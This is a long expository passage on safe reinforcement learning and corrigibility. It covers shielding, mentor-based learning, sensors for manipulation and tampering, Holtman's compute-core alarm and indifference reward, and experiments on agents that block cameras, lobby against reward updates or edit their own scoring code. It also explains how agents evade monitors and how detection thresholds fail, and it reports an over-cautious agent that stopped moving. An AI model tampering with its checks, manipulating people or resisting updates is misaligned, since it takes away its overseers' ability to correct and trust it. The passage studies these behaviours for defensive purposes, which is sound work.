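An engineer can also leave the learning algorithm unchanged and filter its choices before they reach the robot's motors, a method called shielding. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the usual steps in a simulated world where an agent must cross slippery ground near lava. Software first produces a model of the world, then calculates the risk of every action in every state. At each training step, the shield gives the learner a list of permitted actions, so the agent never carries out an action the shield has marked unsafe.

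This protects the agent from its first step, however little it has learned. But the model here comes automatically from the simulated environment, and nobody can export the rules of a real house in the same way. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) write in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* that traditional shields need a complete model to give long-term guarantees. An existing alternative works without one but typically looks only one or a few steps ahead. Such a shield might let the robot roll onto a wet floor because nothing breaks at the next step, even though the robot then can't stop before hitting the table. Their method learns to estimate whether a whole sequence of actions will end safely. It made training considerably safer in simulated navigation tasks, but it has to learn the estimate from experience.

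*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns the shield's model from data. It uses a simulator to sample the result of every action in every state, then builds a shield from a range of models that contains the true one with a chosen level of confidence. The experiments also include a shield built from single best estimates, which often earned high rewards but had no guarantee and could allow unsafe behaviour. For example, if a nudge breaks the vase 30 per cent of the time, five test nudges will all leave it intact about 17 per cent of the time. The best estimate of the risk is then zero, so the shield permits nudging.

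Protecting an agent from its first episode is harder if the shield learns alongside it. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes this approach and reports how many training episodes were unsafe in its experiments. In *ProSh* (2025), the safety guarantee during training depends on the accuracy of a learned estimate of future risk. The paper suggests using a safety margin that adapts to this accuracy to ensure safety early in training, but leaves this to future work.

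### A mentor to ask

An agent can also ask for help. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied how often an agent has to ask if it starts with no experience and must avoid even a single catastrophe.

At each step, the agent either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe over all *T* steps is the product of its chances at each step. An agent that is 99.9 per cent safe at every step therefore has a 37 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 steps. Regret here is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over all *T* steps minus the agent's.

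Their first theorem shows that if the share of steps on which the agent asks for help shrinks to zero as *T* grows, its worst-case expected regret approaches 1. In that worst case, the mentor never causes a catastrophe but the agent almost certainly does. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own correct action, so that advice about one section doesn't help the agent in another. The agent never asks about most sections and has to guess in them. Each wrong guess adds a little risk, and together they make catastrophe nearly certain.

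Their positive theorem rules out such worlds with two assumptions. The first is that advice carries over between similar situations, meaning that the extra risk from copying what the mentor did in another situation is at most proportional to the distance between the two. The second is that the mentor follows a rule from a class that the agent knows and that is simple enough to learn in ordinary conditions where mistakes are not fatal. (Technically, the class must have finite Littlestone dimension, or finite VC dimension with situations that are sufficiently spread out.) The agent mostly follows its best guess at the mentor's rule. It asks the mentor at random every so often, and whenever its situation is too far from any in which the mentor chose the action it is considering. It also asks on the first step, because it has no earlier advice.

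If *n* numbers describe each situation and there are two possible actions, then, leaving out constants and logarithms,

- the regret shrinks like *T*^(−1/(2*n*+1));
- the number of questions grows like *T*^((4*n*+1)/(4*n*+2)).

The regret and the share of steps with a question both go to zero, but can do so very slowly. With *n* = 1 and a million steps, these formulas give a regret of about 0.01, and the agent asks on 10 per cent of steps. With *n* = 10, the regret is about 0.5 and the agent asks on 72 per cent of steps. Reducing that share to 10 per cent would take 10⁴² steps. These are upper bounds for one algorithm, and the constants could change them a lot, but they suggest that an agent in a complicated environment would ask for help often.

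The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the result to agents that must earn reward as well as avoid catastrophe, in worlds with irreversible moves, infinitely many states and no resets. Under similar assumptions, the agent's total shortfall in reward compared with the mentor and the number of questions it asks both grow more slowly than *T*.

Cohen and colleagues also propose an alternative to exploring everything, an agent that hands control to a mentor whenever it would otherwise explore. In the limit, the agent does at least as well as the mentor while handing over control less and less often. They considered having the mentor veto dangerous actions instead, which would interfere less. But they worry that a person may avoid some very dangerous sequences of actions only because those sequences are complicated and unfamiliar, and might not recognise the danger if the agent proposed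 one.

In all these results, the agent is only about as safe as its mentor. If the mentor is wrong about which actions are safe, the agent can still cause harm.

### Allowing an unsafe start

*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to safety as the designer gives the learner less information. The learner balances several goals, but the safety results can be understood without them. If the learner knows a policy whose expected costs are below every limit, and knows what those costs are, then with high probability every policy it runs is safe.

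If the learner knows the policy but not its costs, it first runs the policy repeatedly to measure them. This is safe but can be slow. For the detour, with a margin of 0.05 per trip, a million planned trips and 95 per cent confidence, the robot would make at most about 58,000 trips under the paper's formula before trying anything else (counting each trip as a single decision).

Finally, a safe policy may exist but be unknown to the learner. The learner then needs an estimation phase, during which it may break the limits. It tries one policy after another, giving more weight to the limits most at risk of being broken, and stops when the accumulated results show a large enough margin. Its new "safe policy" is a mixture that picks one of the policies it tried, each with equal probability. Some of these policies may exceed a limit individually, because only the mixture as a whole has to satisfy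 it.

Li and colleagues measure a violation by how far a policy's expected cost exceeds the limit. They prove that, with high probability, the total violation is at most *D* × *t*ₛ, where *t*ₛ is the number of episodes in the estimation phase and *D* is the highest possible cost in one episode. Every policy after that phase is safe. Since no episode can exceed a limit by more than *D*, the bound allows for the worst possible violation in every episode of the phase. It is still useful because the length of the phase doesn't keep growing with the total number of episodes.

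It may still be long. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of episodes that is enough for the phase to finish is

(*H*⁴*S*²*A* + *nD*²) / ρ²,

where *S* is the number of states, *A* the number of actions, *n* now the number of limits, and ρ the largest margin that any policy can achieve on all the limits at once. A small world with 10 steps per episode, 100 states, 4 actions, one limit and a margin of 1 already gives about 400 million. This is a worst-case guarantee, and a real learner might need far fewer. Even a bounded total is not very reassuring if a single violation could injure someone.

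### Where the knowledge comes from

Holtman's word "typically" allows for learners like these, which can keep within a limit from their first episode, with high probability, if someone supplies the right knowledge beforehand. But the guarantee for the robot's behaviour depends on that knowledge being correct, and the proof doesn't establish whether the designer was right about the detour or the plumber.

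Too few demonstrations can also leave an agent too cautious to do its task. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision*, Quessy, Richardson and East (2025) trained simulated agents on recorded demonstrations and had them learn which states were safe before they practised on their own. In one task, the agent had to steer around a block. With fewer than 125 demonstrations, it never learned to reach the goal. Its early attempts failed, the set of states it classified as safe shrank, and it eventually stayed at its starting position because it predicted that every move would be unsafe. When recent runs of failed episodes were discarded from its memory, the agent needed only 25 demonstrations.

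Some demonstrations in these experiments reached the goal, and others broke the constraint on purpose so that the agent could learn where the boundary was. Breaking the constraint does no damage in a simulator, but for a household robot, someone would have to break real objects, such as vases, before the robot arrived.

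## Sensors for restrained humans and for break-ins

A video system can easily recognise a broken vase, but it is harder for it to check Holtman's other predicate, `human_is_restrained`, which protects people on their way to the input terminal. Suppose the owner is crossing the kitchen to the terminal to send a new reward function, under which the robot expects to collect 50 fewer points. The robot loses 100 points if the video system detects it holding her back. If the robot's model is accurate, it won't grab her, but it can still keep her away from the terminal in other ways.

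### What the camera misses

The robot could restrain her without touching her, by closing the kitchen door or parking across the doorway. It could deceive her by telling her the update has already arrived. It could delay her by asking a question about the boxes whenever she heads for the panel. It could also persuade her that the old instructions were fine by carefully choosing which true facts to tell her.

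Lobbying needs no physical contact either. In one of Holtman's simulations, an agent runs a car factory, and people will eventually send it a reward function that penalises petrol cars. At each step it can build ten petrol cars, or build nine and use the remaining resources to lobby for postponing the update. Without a safeguard, the best policy includes lobbying, and if the lobbying is effective enough, the update never comes, even though `human_is_restrained` would be false throughout.

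The predicate can also be true when nothing is wrong. If the owner slips on the wet floor and the robot catches her, a video system may well classify the catch as restraint.

A designer could add more predicates, such as whether the robot is blocking a door, which a camera can detect. Checking for deception would require comparing what the robot told the owner, what is true and what she came to believe. Persuasion is even harder to check for, because some of it is welcome. If the owner is about to send the boxes to the garden in the rain, the robot should probably mention the rain.

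### No clear signal for manipulation

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, give detailed reasons that support Holtman's doubt that any sensor could give a clear signal of unwanted manipulation. They describe manipulation in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm, and each is hard to measure:

- A system can have an incentive to manipulate people and never act on it.
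- Establishing intent may require access to the system's world model and objective, which are often only implicit.
- People may not know whether a system influenced them covertly, and asking them can prompt them to say yes.
- One definition of harm asks whether the person would have been better off without the action, so someone has to estimate how the person would have changed anyway.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind built something close to a manipulation sensor for *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. Their nine studies had 10,101 participants, many of whom talked to the language model Gemini 3 Pro while it tried to change their views. In the public policy conversations, a second language model checked every response for eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one cue in 30.3 per cent of responses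 when the researchers instructed Gemini to use them, and in 8.8 per cent when they gave it only a hidden goal.

Both versions changed people's beliefs about policy more than a set of printed arguments did, and the researchers found no significant difference between the two versions. Yet a penalty on cues would have applied to one version more than three times as often as to the other. Some of the change in belief may have come from honest arguments, which the study's measure of success doesn't separate from manipulation.

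Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as influence that gets around a person's ability to reason, and distinguish it from coercion, which forcibly restricts a person's choices. Restraining someone is therefore coercion, so `human_is_restrained` doesn't detect manipulation.

### Why an agent searches for loopholes

A gap in a sensor matters more if the agent is a planner than if it would come across the gap only by accident. A planner compares the expected rewards of many plans, and a penalty lowers the scores only of plans that the planner expects to trigger the sensor. If the planner finds 1,000 ways to postpone an update and the penalty rules out 990, it will choose the best of the other ten. A more capable planner will usually find more plans that avoid the penalty.

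Holtman points out that an agent with an input terminal would, by default, gain from getting people to upload a reward function that gives it more reward, possibly an infinite amount. He therefore expects the agent to be "very motivated to find and exploit loopholes" in any penalty for manipulation. If the agent's calculation included an infinite reward, a finite penalty would not deter it even from plans that were certain to set off the sensor.

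Learning agents find simple sensor loopholes even in tiny worlds. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, used a gridworld in which an agent monitored by a camera is supposed to score with one box. If it first blocks the camera with another box, it can score twice without a penalty. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in the original release, an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the loophole in 91.5 per cent of runs and did the intended task in 7.7 per cent.

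Farquhar and colleagues observe that the usual remedy, changing the reward after someone notices the bad behaviour, works only if someone can notice it. They instead restrict the agent's planning by rewarding each action only for its immediate result and for an overseer's opinion of how useful it will be later. The agent then has no incentive to block the camera now so that it can score again later. This reduced the exploitation rate to zero, and the agent did the intended task in 99.9 per cent of runs. The method doesn't remove the incentive for tampering that is rewarded within a single step, and it depends on a good overseer. When Heath replaced the perfect overseer with a learned one in short training runs, the best version still never exploited the loophole, but it did the intended task only 11.9 per cent of the time.

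### An alarm around the compute core

Holtman's most developed world predicate concerns break-ins at the agent's own compute core. His 2021 paper uses an example to explain why an agent might break in. The agent makes paperclips, and a sensor counts them and sends the number to the core's input registers, which are small memory cells. The reward function reads these registers, so the agent can raise its reward by making more paperclips, altering the sensor, or writing a larger number straight into the registers.

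Writing to the registers is especially dangerous because it could damage other parts of the core, including its safety software. Internal properties such as indifference hold only while the core works as designed. Tampering is also very tempting to the agent, because a register that could hold a number like 10^10,000 would make even a 1 per cent chance of success attractive.

Holtman first limits the prize. The reward becomes min(*M*, count), where *M* is a high estimate of how many paperclips the agent could really make in one step. He suggests *M* = 5,000. If the discount factor is 0.99, the largest total reward that tampering could bring is

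*B* = 5,000 / (1 − 0.99) = 500,000.

The cap alone may be enough in some cases, because the agent can't make paperclips with resources it uses for tampering. An agent that makes 2,500 paperclips per step without tampering already expects a total of 250,000, so tampering could gain it at most another 250,000.

The second measure is a burglar alarm. In the 2020 design, where the agent runs a car factory, the core stands in a separate building with about five metres of mostly empty space around it. Sensors on the core's surface monitor this space. If a new object enters it, they alert human responders and send a breach signal to the core. The agent then stops taking random exploratory actions until the breach is over. Holtman recommends a similar zone around the production sensor and strong encryption on the cable between the sensor and the core.

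This predicate is much easier to define than manipulation because nothing is supposed to enter the space, so the alarm doesn't have to distinguish good visits from bad ones. A household robot's owner can't be surrounded by five metres of empty space, because the owner needs to talk to the robot and sometimes needs its advice.

### How large the penalty must be

With the alarm in place, the reward for each step is

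min(*M*, count) − *β* × *B* × breach,

where breach is 1 while the alarm detects a breach and 0 otherwise. The designer chooses *β*. If it is greater than 1, a detected breach that lasts a single step costs more than tampering could ever bring.

The agent may expect to avoid detection, however. Let *p* be its estimate of the chance that the alarm detects a break-in lasting one step. The expected penalty is *p* × *β* × *B*, and the gain is at most *B*. The penalty therefore outweighs the largest possible gain only if

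*p* × *β* × *B* > *B*, which means *p* > 1/*β*.

With *β* = 200, the threshold is 0.5 per cent. Holtman considers a plan with a 99 per cent chance of success. Its 1 per cent chance of detection carries an expected penalty of 0.01 × 200 × 500,000 = 1,000,000 points, twice the largest possible gain, so the agent has no reason to try it. If the agent put the chance of detection at 0.1 per cent, the expected penalty would be 100,000 points, and the break-in could be worth up to 400,000 net.

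Planning the break-in for later doesn't change the threshold, because discounting shrinks the penalty and the gain by the same factor. The threshold is lower if the agent has less to gain, and is 0.25 per cent for the agent that honestly makes 2,500 paperclips per step.

The formula uses the agent's own estimate, as with the penalty for breaking a vase. A sensor that catches 999 out of 1,000 intruders won't deter an agent whose learned model predicts that the sensor catches one in 1,000.

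### The robot with pink polka dots

Holtman illustrates this with a thought experiment. The agent considers painting pink polka dots on one of its robots and driving it into the core's building to inject false production figures. The agent has no training data about a polka-dotted robot near the alarm, so its learning system has to extrapolate. It wrongly predicts that the alarm has only a 0.027 per cent chance of triggering the penalty in each step the robot spends in the building.

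The story doesn't specify *β*, but the numbers from the paperclip example illustrate the problem. With *β* = 200, the penalty for a detected breach is 100,000,000 points per step. The agent multiplies this by 0.00027 to get an expected penalty of 27,000 points per step. In the story, the robot enters the building eight steps after the agent begins the plan, and the core's software becomes corrupt at step 15. The expected penalty for seven steps in the building is 189,000 points (ignoring the discount), well below the 500,000 that tampering might bring, so the plan looks worthwhile to the agent.

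The actual alarm uses radar and detects the robot at step 8. This gives the learning system a new example. An average learner would raise its estimate in response, but Holtman supposes that this one doesn't do so in time. From step 15, the agent no longer satisfies S2, its indifference to who controls the terminal. At step 20, the corrupted software makes the factory explode, killing several people nearby.

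A designer could have prevented this with a larger penalty. *β* would have to exceed about 530 for seven steps in the building, and about 3,700 for a single step. But the designer would need to know about the mistaken 0.027 per cent in advance to choose either number.

Holtman considers this chain of errors unlikely, and expects predicting whether radar will detect a robot to be easier than many predictions a self-driving car must make. Engineers could also test a learning system on such cases in simulation. He is more worried about estimating the risk of a different mistake, in which the agent changes the factory's equipment to speed up production and unknowingly starts a process that ends in an explosion 20 minutes later. The alarm would not go off because nothing enters the space around the core.

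A newly switched-on learner might have no motive to break in. Holtman allows that the learner's model may treat the core as something no physical action can alter. The dangerous period would begin if the learner discovered that it could change the registers while it still didn't know how well the alarm works. Training in a simulator could teach it about the alarm first, but the formula doesn't guarantee that order.

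### A penalty can be too large

Setting *β* to a million would deter any plan with more than a one-in-a-million chance of detection, but the agent would also incur the penalty if a lost cleaner or a falling roof panel set off the breach signal. Like `vase_is_broken`, the signal doesn't record who is responsible.

The agent therefore has a reason to prevent breaches by others. Eliminating a chance *q* of an imminent one-step breach is worth *q* × *β* × *B* to it. When *q* equals 1/*β*, this comes to *B*, the most it could earn from production. With *β* = 200, the agent would give up all its production to remove a 0.5 per cent chance that someone wanders in, and with *β* at a million, it would do so for a chance of one in a million. Raising *β* to deter tampering that is harder to detect also makes the agent care more about increasingly unlikely accidents.

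Holtman warns that such an agent would divert resources from production to building defences around the safety zones. This would be wasteful and could endanger people who never meant to attack anything. He recommends that people monitor the effects of the settings and adjust the settings through the input terminal.

He proposes a decoy, instead of a larger penalty, for an agent that finds an easy way to fool the alarm. A button is placed inside another alarmed zone, and pressing it earns more than *B*. The penalty for a detected breach of this zone is larger than the button's reward but smaller than the penalty for a breach at the core. An agent that discovers how to fool the sensors should therefore go to the button first, and pressing it shuts the agent down. The design keeps the shutdown out of the agent's planning, so the agent has no reason to disable it beforehand. The decoy might even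 have stopped the robot with polka dots, if that robot had made the same mistake about the sensors around the button.

The agent can still stage a fake scene in front of the production sensor, such as a row of convincing dummy cars, without entering the zone around it. Holtman addresses this by letting people correct the reward function through the input terminal once they discover the trick.

### Detecting tampering in software

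Recent experiments on tampering mostly involve language models that write and run code. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) studies *measurement tampering*, which it defines as manipulating several measurements to create the illusion of a good result.

Atinafu and Cohen (2026) tested something similar to the alarm around the core in *RewardHackingAgents*. Their agents had to improve a machine-learning model and could edit the program that scored it. The researchers checked whether this program had changed and compared its result with a trusted score. Agents built on two open language models tried to change the scoring in about half of all runs, without being told to. None of these attempts succeeded when the researchers calculated the score with a clean copy of the program outside the agents' reach, but the median run took 25 to 31 per cent longer. The protection covered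 only the scoring program, so scripted attacks that read the test data during training still succeeded every time until the researchers blocked that too.

Checking a file for any change works when the file should never change, just as the alarm works when a space should stay empty. But some agents are supposed to rewrite the code around them. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) studies agents that repeatedly revise their own harness, the software that runs a language model, scores its work and keeps the records. A tampering edit might replace the measured accuracy with a perfect score just before the program saves it.

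The detection test used recorded revisions from three such systems. The language model GPT 5.6 Sol inserted pairs of edits into them, each with one tampering edit and one harmless edit that had the same apparent purpose and location. Several models, including Sol, then had to identify the lines that contained tampering.

| Auditor | Tampering edits found | Harmless edits wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
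| GPT 5.6 Sol | 86.7% | 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.2% | 9.4% |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 74.9% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 24.8% | 0.2% |

Wang and colleagues also ran Luna, one of the cheaper auditors, on published records from five real systems. It reported tampering in 18.3 to 84.6 per cent of revisions, depending on the system. Some of these reports are probably false alarms, and Luna probably missed some tampering. In the two systems with the longest runs, some of the reported edits from the first ten revisions were still present in the final agent, 80 to 100 revisions later.

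These auditors would make poor triggers for a penalty as large as the one around the core. If a designer used Claude Opus 5's verdict as the breach signal, with *β* = 200, an agent that couldn't predict the false alarms would expect a penalty of 0.094 × 200 × *B* for each harmless edit. That is almost 19 times the most it could ever earn, so it would stop editing altogether. An agent that could predict the auditor's mistakes could keep tampering by making edits like the 16 per cent that the auditor missed, and the experiment didn't even involve a search for edits that would escape detection. A verdict of this quality is more useful as a reason for a person to look at the code.

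## An agent indifferent to changes in its reward function

A penalty for manipulation works only if a sensor detects the manipulation and the penalty outweighs what the agent could gain. Holtman's input terminal agent needs no such sensor, because its reward is designed so that it gains nothing by influencing the terminal's signal. In the kitchen example, the owner is on her way to send a reward function under which the robot expects 50 fewer points. Holtman's design would give the robot 50 extra points when the change arrives. The robot then expects the same total whether she sends the update now, next week or never, so it has no reason to delay her. If the robot expected 50 more points under the new reward function, the design would subtract 50, and the robot would have no reason to hurry her.

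### A reward function inside another

The agent has two reward functions. The payload reward function is the one people last sent through the terminal, such as 10 points for each box delivered to the attic. The container reward function never changes. It adds the compensation to the reward from the payload, and the agent maximises the total.

To define the container, Holtman splits the world state *s* into three parts:

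- *i* is the signal that the compute core receives from the terminal at this step, which is the current payload;
- *p* is the signal from the previous step;
- *x* is everything else, including the vase, the owner's thoughts and the physical panel.

The agent needs *p*, a copy of the previous signal, because its reward function takes only the current and next world states as input. Without *p*, it could not detect that the payload had just changed.

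A payload scores only what happens in *x*, so *i*(*x*, *x*′) is the number of points the current payload gives when the rest of the world goes from *x* to *x*′. Let *V*(*f*, *s*) be the expected discounted total for an agent that starts in state *s* and maximises the payload *f* forever, whatever comes through the terminal. The container reward for a step from *s* to *s*′ is then

*R*(*s*, *s*′) = *i*(*x*, *x*′) + *V*(*p*, *s*) − *V*(*i*, *s*).

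The first term rewards work on the current payload. *V*(*p*, *s*) is what the agent could have expected if the previous payload had stayed in place, and *V*(*i*, *s*) is what it can expect under the current one. The balancing term is the difference, *V*(*p*, *s*) − *V*(*i*, *s*). At most steps *i* and *p* are the same function, so the difference is zero. At the first step after an update, it equals what the agent lost through the change, and it is negative if the agent gained.

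The balancing term does not weaken the new instructions. It depends only on the agent's current state, so the agent gets the same compensation whatever it does next and can still earn more by doing what the new payload rewards.

### A three-step example

Holtman illustrates the arithmetic with the car factory described earlier. The first payload gives 2 points for a petrol car and 1 for an electric car. The second deducts 2 points for a petrol car and still gives 1 for an electric car. The agent builds ten cars per step, so it earns 20 points per step from petrol cars under the first payload and 10 from electric cars under the second.

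Suppose the factory runs for three steps, and people either leave the payload alone or replace it after the first step. The table shows the discounted rewards.

| Step | No update | Update after the first step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 20γ | 10γ + balancing term |
| 3 | 20γ² | 10γ² |

When the second step begins, the old payload would have brought 20γ + 20γ² over the remaining two steps, and the new one will bring 10γ + 10γ². The balancing term is the difference, 10γ + 10γ². Adding up the right-hand column gives

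20 + 10γ + (10γ + 10γ²) + 10γ² = 20 + 20γ + 20γ²,

which is the total without an update. With γ = 0.9, both columns come to 54.2 points. Without the balancing term the update would have cost the agent 17.1 points, and it would have had a reason to prevent it.

The same calculation removes the incentive to upload a payload with extremely high rewards. If the agent tricked someone into sending a reward function that gave 10^10,000 points per step, the balancing term would subtract everything the agent expected to gain from it.

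### Why the agent calculates the balance itself

A designer could try to balance the rewards in advance. In an earlier paper, *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020), the factory has a button that stops petrol car production, and the agent can lobby people to press it earlier or later. Holtman varied the reward for each electric car made after the button is pressed. The agent lobbied for a later press at 1.5 points and an earlier one at 2.5. It did not lobby at 2 points, where ten electric cars are worth as much as ten petrol cars were before the press.

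People have to put this balance in the reward function before they switch the agent on, which is impossible if nobody knows yet what the next payload will be. If they choose the value when they press the button, the agent has a reason to try to influence their choice. Holtman credits Stuart Armstrong, who developed several indifference methods, with the insight that the agent can calculate the right compensation itself when the change happens.

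Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards*, call this compensation a corrective reward. Their example is a robot that works at the door of a concert and later at the bar. It is rewarded at the door for giving wristbands only to people old enough to drink, and at the bar for serving people who have wristbands. A robot that maximises the sum of both rewards gives everyone a wristband so that it can serve more drinks later. If it receives a corrective reward when it changes jobs, it gains nothing by handing out extra wristbands, so it gives wristbands only to people who look old enough and later serves whoever is wearing one.

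Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that the correction isn't stable, because an agent that deleted it would neither gain nor lose expected reward. Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* addresses this risk with a more detailed model in which agents can alter their own reward functions. He finds that these agents have an incentive to protect key parts of the safety layer, although a sufficiently hostile environment could still break that layer.

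### The two properties and their conditions

Holtman proves two properties of the agent with this container reward. The first, S1, is that it acts as if its current payload will never change. Let π(*s*) be the action this agent takes in state *s*, and let π(*f*, *s*) be the action of an agent that maximises the payload *f* forever. S1 says that

π(*s*) = π(*i*, *s*) for every world state *s* = (*i*, *p*, *x*).

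If the current payload rewards deliveries to the attic, the robot chooses as if it will deliver boxes there forever, even if its model predicts with certainty that the owner will change the destination at noon. After noon, *i* is a different function, and the robot acts as if that one will last forever.

S1 needs a condition on the terminal, C1. Whatever the agent does, the next value of *p* must be the current value of *i*:

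*p*′ = *i* in every next state that has a positive probability.

The terminal hardware maintains this record, and the condition can fail if someone damages the terminal. Without a correct *p*, the agent would receive the wrong compensation or none at all.

The second property, S2, is the agent's indifference to what controls the terminal's future signals. It requires the agent to take the same action in two worlds that differ only in that respect. Holtman splits the rule for how each world responds to actions into two parts. One gives the probabilities of the next signal, and the other gives the probabilities of the next *x*. Only the first part may differ between the two worlds.

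S2 needs C1 and also C2, a condition on the world around the compute core. Changing the signal must not by itself change what happens in the rest of the world. In symbols,

*P*(*x*′ | *i*₁, *p*₁, *x*, *a*) = *P*(*x*′ | *i*₂, *p*₂, *x*, *a*)

for every *x*, every action *a* and every pair of signal values. The signal may still influence the world through the agent's actions, which is how the boxes end up in the attic.

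C2 fails if, for example, an engineer connects a lamp to the robot's memory that turns red whenever the payload stored there rewards deliveries to the garden. The stored signal then changes the light in the kitchen without any action by the robot, and a red light might bring the owner running. A camera pointed at the panel doesn't cause this problem, even if what it sees matches the stored signal perfectly, because the panel is part of *x* and the camera measures one part of *x* from another. Holtman describes a modified design for which S2 holds without C2.

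### Proving S1

The proof starts with an agent that has only *n* steps left. Let *V*ₙ(*f*, *s*) be the expected total for an agent that maximises a fixed payload *f* for *n* steps, and let *W*ₙ(*s*) be the expected total container reward for Holtman's agent over the same number of steps. In this version, the balancing term also counts only the steps that are left. Holtman shows by induction that

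*W*ₙ(*s*) = *V*ₙ(*p*, *s*).

In words, the agent always expects exactly what it would have expected if the previous payload had stayed.

With no steps left, both sides are zero. Now suppose the equation holds for *n* steps, and consider an agent with *n* + 1 steps left. It chooses the action with the highest expected value of

*i*(*x*, *x*′) + *V*ₙ₊₁(*p*, *s*) − *V*ₙ₊₁(*i*, *s*) + γ*W*ₙ(*s*′).

1. The equation for *n* steps allows us to replace *W*ₙ(*s*′) with *V*ₙ(*p*′, *s*′).
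2. By C1, *p*′ is the current payload *i*, so this is *V*ₙ(*i*, *s*′). Whatever payload arrives next, the agent values the next state by the current one.
3. The two terms in the middle depend only on the present state. They add the same amount to every action, so they can't affect which action is best. The agent therefore maximises the expected value of *i*(*x*, *x*′) + γ*V*ₙ(*i*, *s*′). An agent with the fixed payload *i* maximises exactly the same expression, so the two take the same action, provided they break ties in the same way. This is S1 for *n* + 1 steps.
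4. The highest expected value of that expression is, by definition, *V*ₙ₊₁(*i*, *s*). Adding the two middle terms back gives *V*ₙ₊₁(*i*, *s*) + *V*ₙ₊₁(*p*, *s*) − *V*ₙ₊₁(*i*, *s*), which is *V*ₙ₊₁(*p*, *s*). The equation therefore holds for *n* + 1 steps too.

Holtman extends the result to an agent that runs forever by letting *n* grow without limit. The totals converge to finite values if γ is less than 1 and the rewards a payload can give are bounded. This excludes a payload that gives infinite reward, for which the balancing term could require subtracting infinity from infinity.

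The last step of Holtman's written proof mistakenly gives the agent's value in the limit as *V*(*i*, *s*). The induction gives *V*(*p*, *s*), and the three-step example confirms this. Just after the update, with two steps left, the agent expects 20 + 20γ points, which is the value under the old payload *p*. The value under the new payload *i* is 10 + 10γ.

With *i* in the formula, the agent would value the next state by whichever payload arrived next, and would care which one it was. With *p* restored, steps 1 to 3 work for an agent that runs forever as well as for one with a limited life, so S1 is true as stated.

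### Proving S2

By S1, Holtman's agent acts like an agent with the fixed payload *i*, so it is enough to show that every agent with a fixed payload *f* acts the same in both worlds.

The proof is another induction on the number of steps left. It shows that *V*ₙ(*f*, *s*) depends only on *x*, and that it is the same number in both worlds. With no steps left, it is zero everywhere. If the claim holds for *n* steps, an agent with *n* + 1 steps left chooses the action with the highest expected value of

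*f*(*x*, *x*′) + γ*V*ₙ(*f*, *s*′).

The payload depends only on *x* and *x*′, and by assumption the value of the next state depends only on *x*′. So the agent needs only the probability of each possible *x*′, which by C2 does not depend on the current signals. These probabilities are the same in both worlds because the worlds differ only in how the terminal produces its next signal. The probabilities of the next signals add up to 1 in either world, so they drop out of the calculation. The agent therefore chooses the same action in both worlds and expects the same total, which completes the induction.

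Neither proof requires a particular list of actions. S1 and S2 hold for lobbying, lying and blocking doors alike, as long as the only benefit of these actions to the agent would be a different signal from the terminal. If a lie about the update also helped the agent build more cars, the agent could still lie for that reason.

### The car factory simulation

Holtman compared this agent with a baseline agent that lacks the balancing term. Both ran the car factory for 25 steps, starting with the payload that favours petrol cars. Unless the agent lobbies, people send the new payload just after its sixth action. Each time the agent lobbies, it makes one fewer car and delays the update by *L* steps, where *L* is its lobbying power. The simulated agents know exactly how their world works and plan perfectly, so they have nothing to learn.

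With *L* = 1, the baseline agent builds ten petrol cars at each of its first five steps and then starts to lobby. Lobbying reduces its reward for the current step from 20 points to 18, but keeps the old payload in force for one more step, when it can earn 20 points from petrol cars instead of 10 from electric ones. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the agent keeps lobbying and the factory never builds an electric car.

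Ignoring the discount, an agent that never lobbied would earn 6 × 20 + 19 × 10 = 310 points. The baseline agent lobbies at 19 of its 25 steps and earns 6 × 20 + 19 × 18 = 462. It waits until the sixth step because discounting gives less weight to points lost later. Stronger lobbyists need to lobby less often, and with *L* = 5 the agent lobbies once every five steps.

The agent with the balancing term never lobbies, at any value of *L* that Holtman tried from 0 to 5. It builds petrol cars for six steps, accepts the update and builds electric cars for the remaining 19. Its container reward, again without discounting, is 500: 120 points for petrol cars, 190 for electric cars and 190 from the balancing term. If it lobbied once with *L* = 1, it would get one more step of petrol production, but the balancing term would shrink accordingly. Its total would be 498, because it would lose one petrol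 car and gain nothing in return.

S1 already implies this result, because an agent that acts as if the petrol payload will last forever gains nothing from a delay. The simulation therefore illustrates the theorem more than it provides independent evidence for it. Holtman also points out that the safety layer makes the agent safer, but not necessarily the whole toy world. If people changed their minds and sent the petrol payload again, the agent would go back to building petrol cars and do nothing to stop global warming. In a second version of the factory, where people can also respond to a broken terminal, the agent does sometimes lobby.

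### Planning in an edited model

In 2021, Holtman described the same behaviour more simply. A designer can edit the learned model before the agent plans with it. Holtman calls this counterfactual planning because the world in the edited model is deliberately different from the real one.

He starts with an agent whose model is not edited. It scores the result of each step in its plan with the payload it predicts will be in force by then. Suppose it can either make 10 paperclips, for 10 points, or use its actuators to upload a payload that gives 10^10,000 points per step. Uploading earns nothing at the first step and an enormous amount at the second, so the agent uploads.

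The safer agent uses the same learned model with some connections changed. Holtman draws the model as a diagram in which arrows show what influences what. Let *I*₀ be the terminal's current signal and *I*₁, *I*₂ and so on its later signals. In the unedited diagram, each later signal has an arrow to the reward for its own step. Holtman moves these arrows to start at *I*₀, so the current payload determines the reward at every step of the plan. He also deletes the arrows from the terminal's signals to the agent's planned actions. If the arrow from *I*₁ to the second action remained, *I*₁ could still influence the reward through that action.

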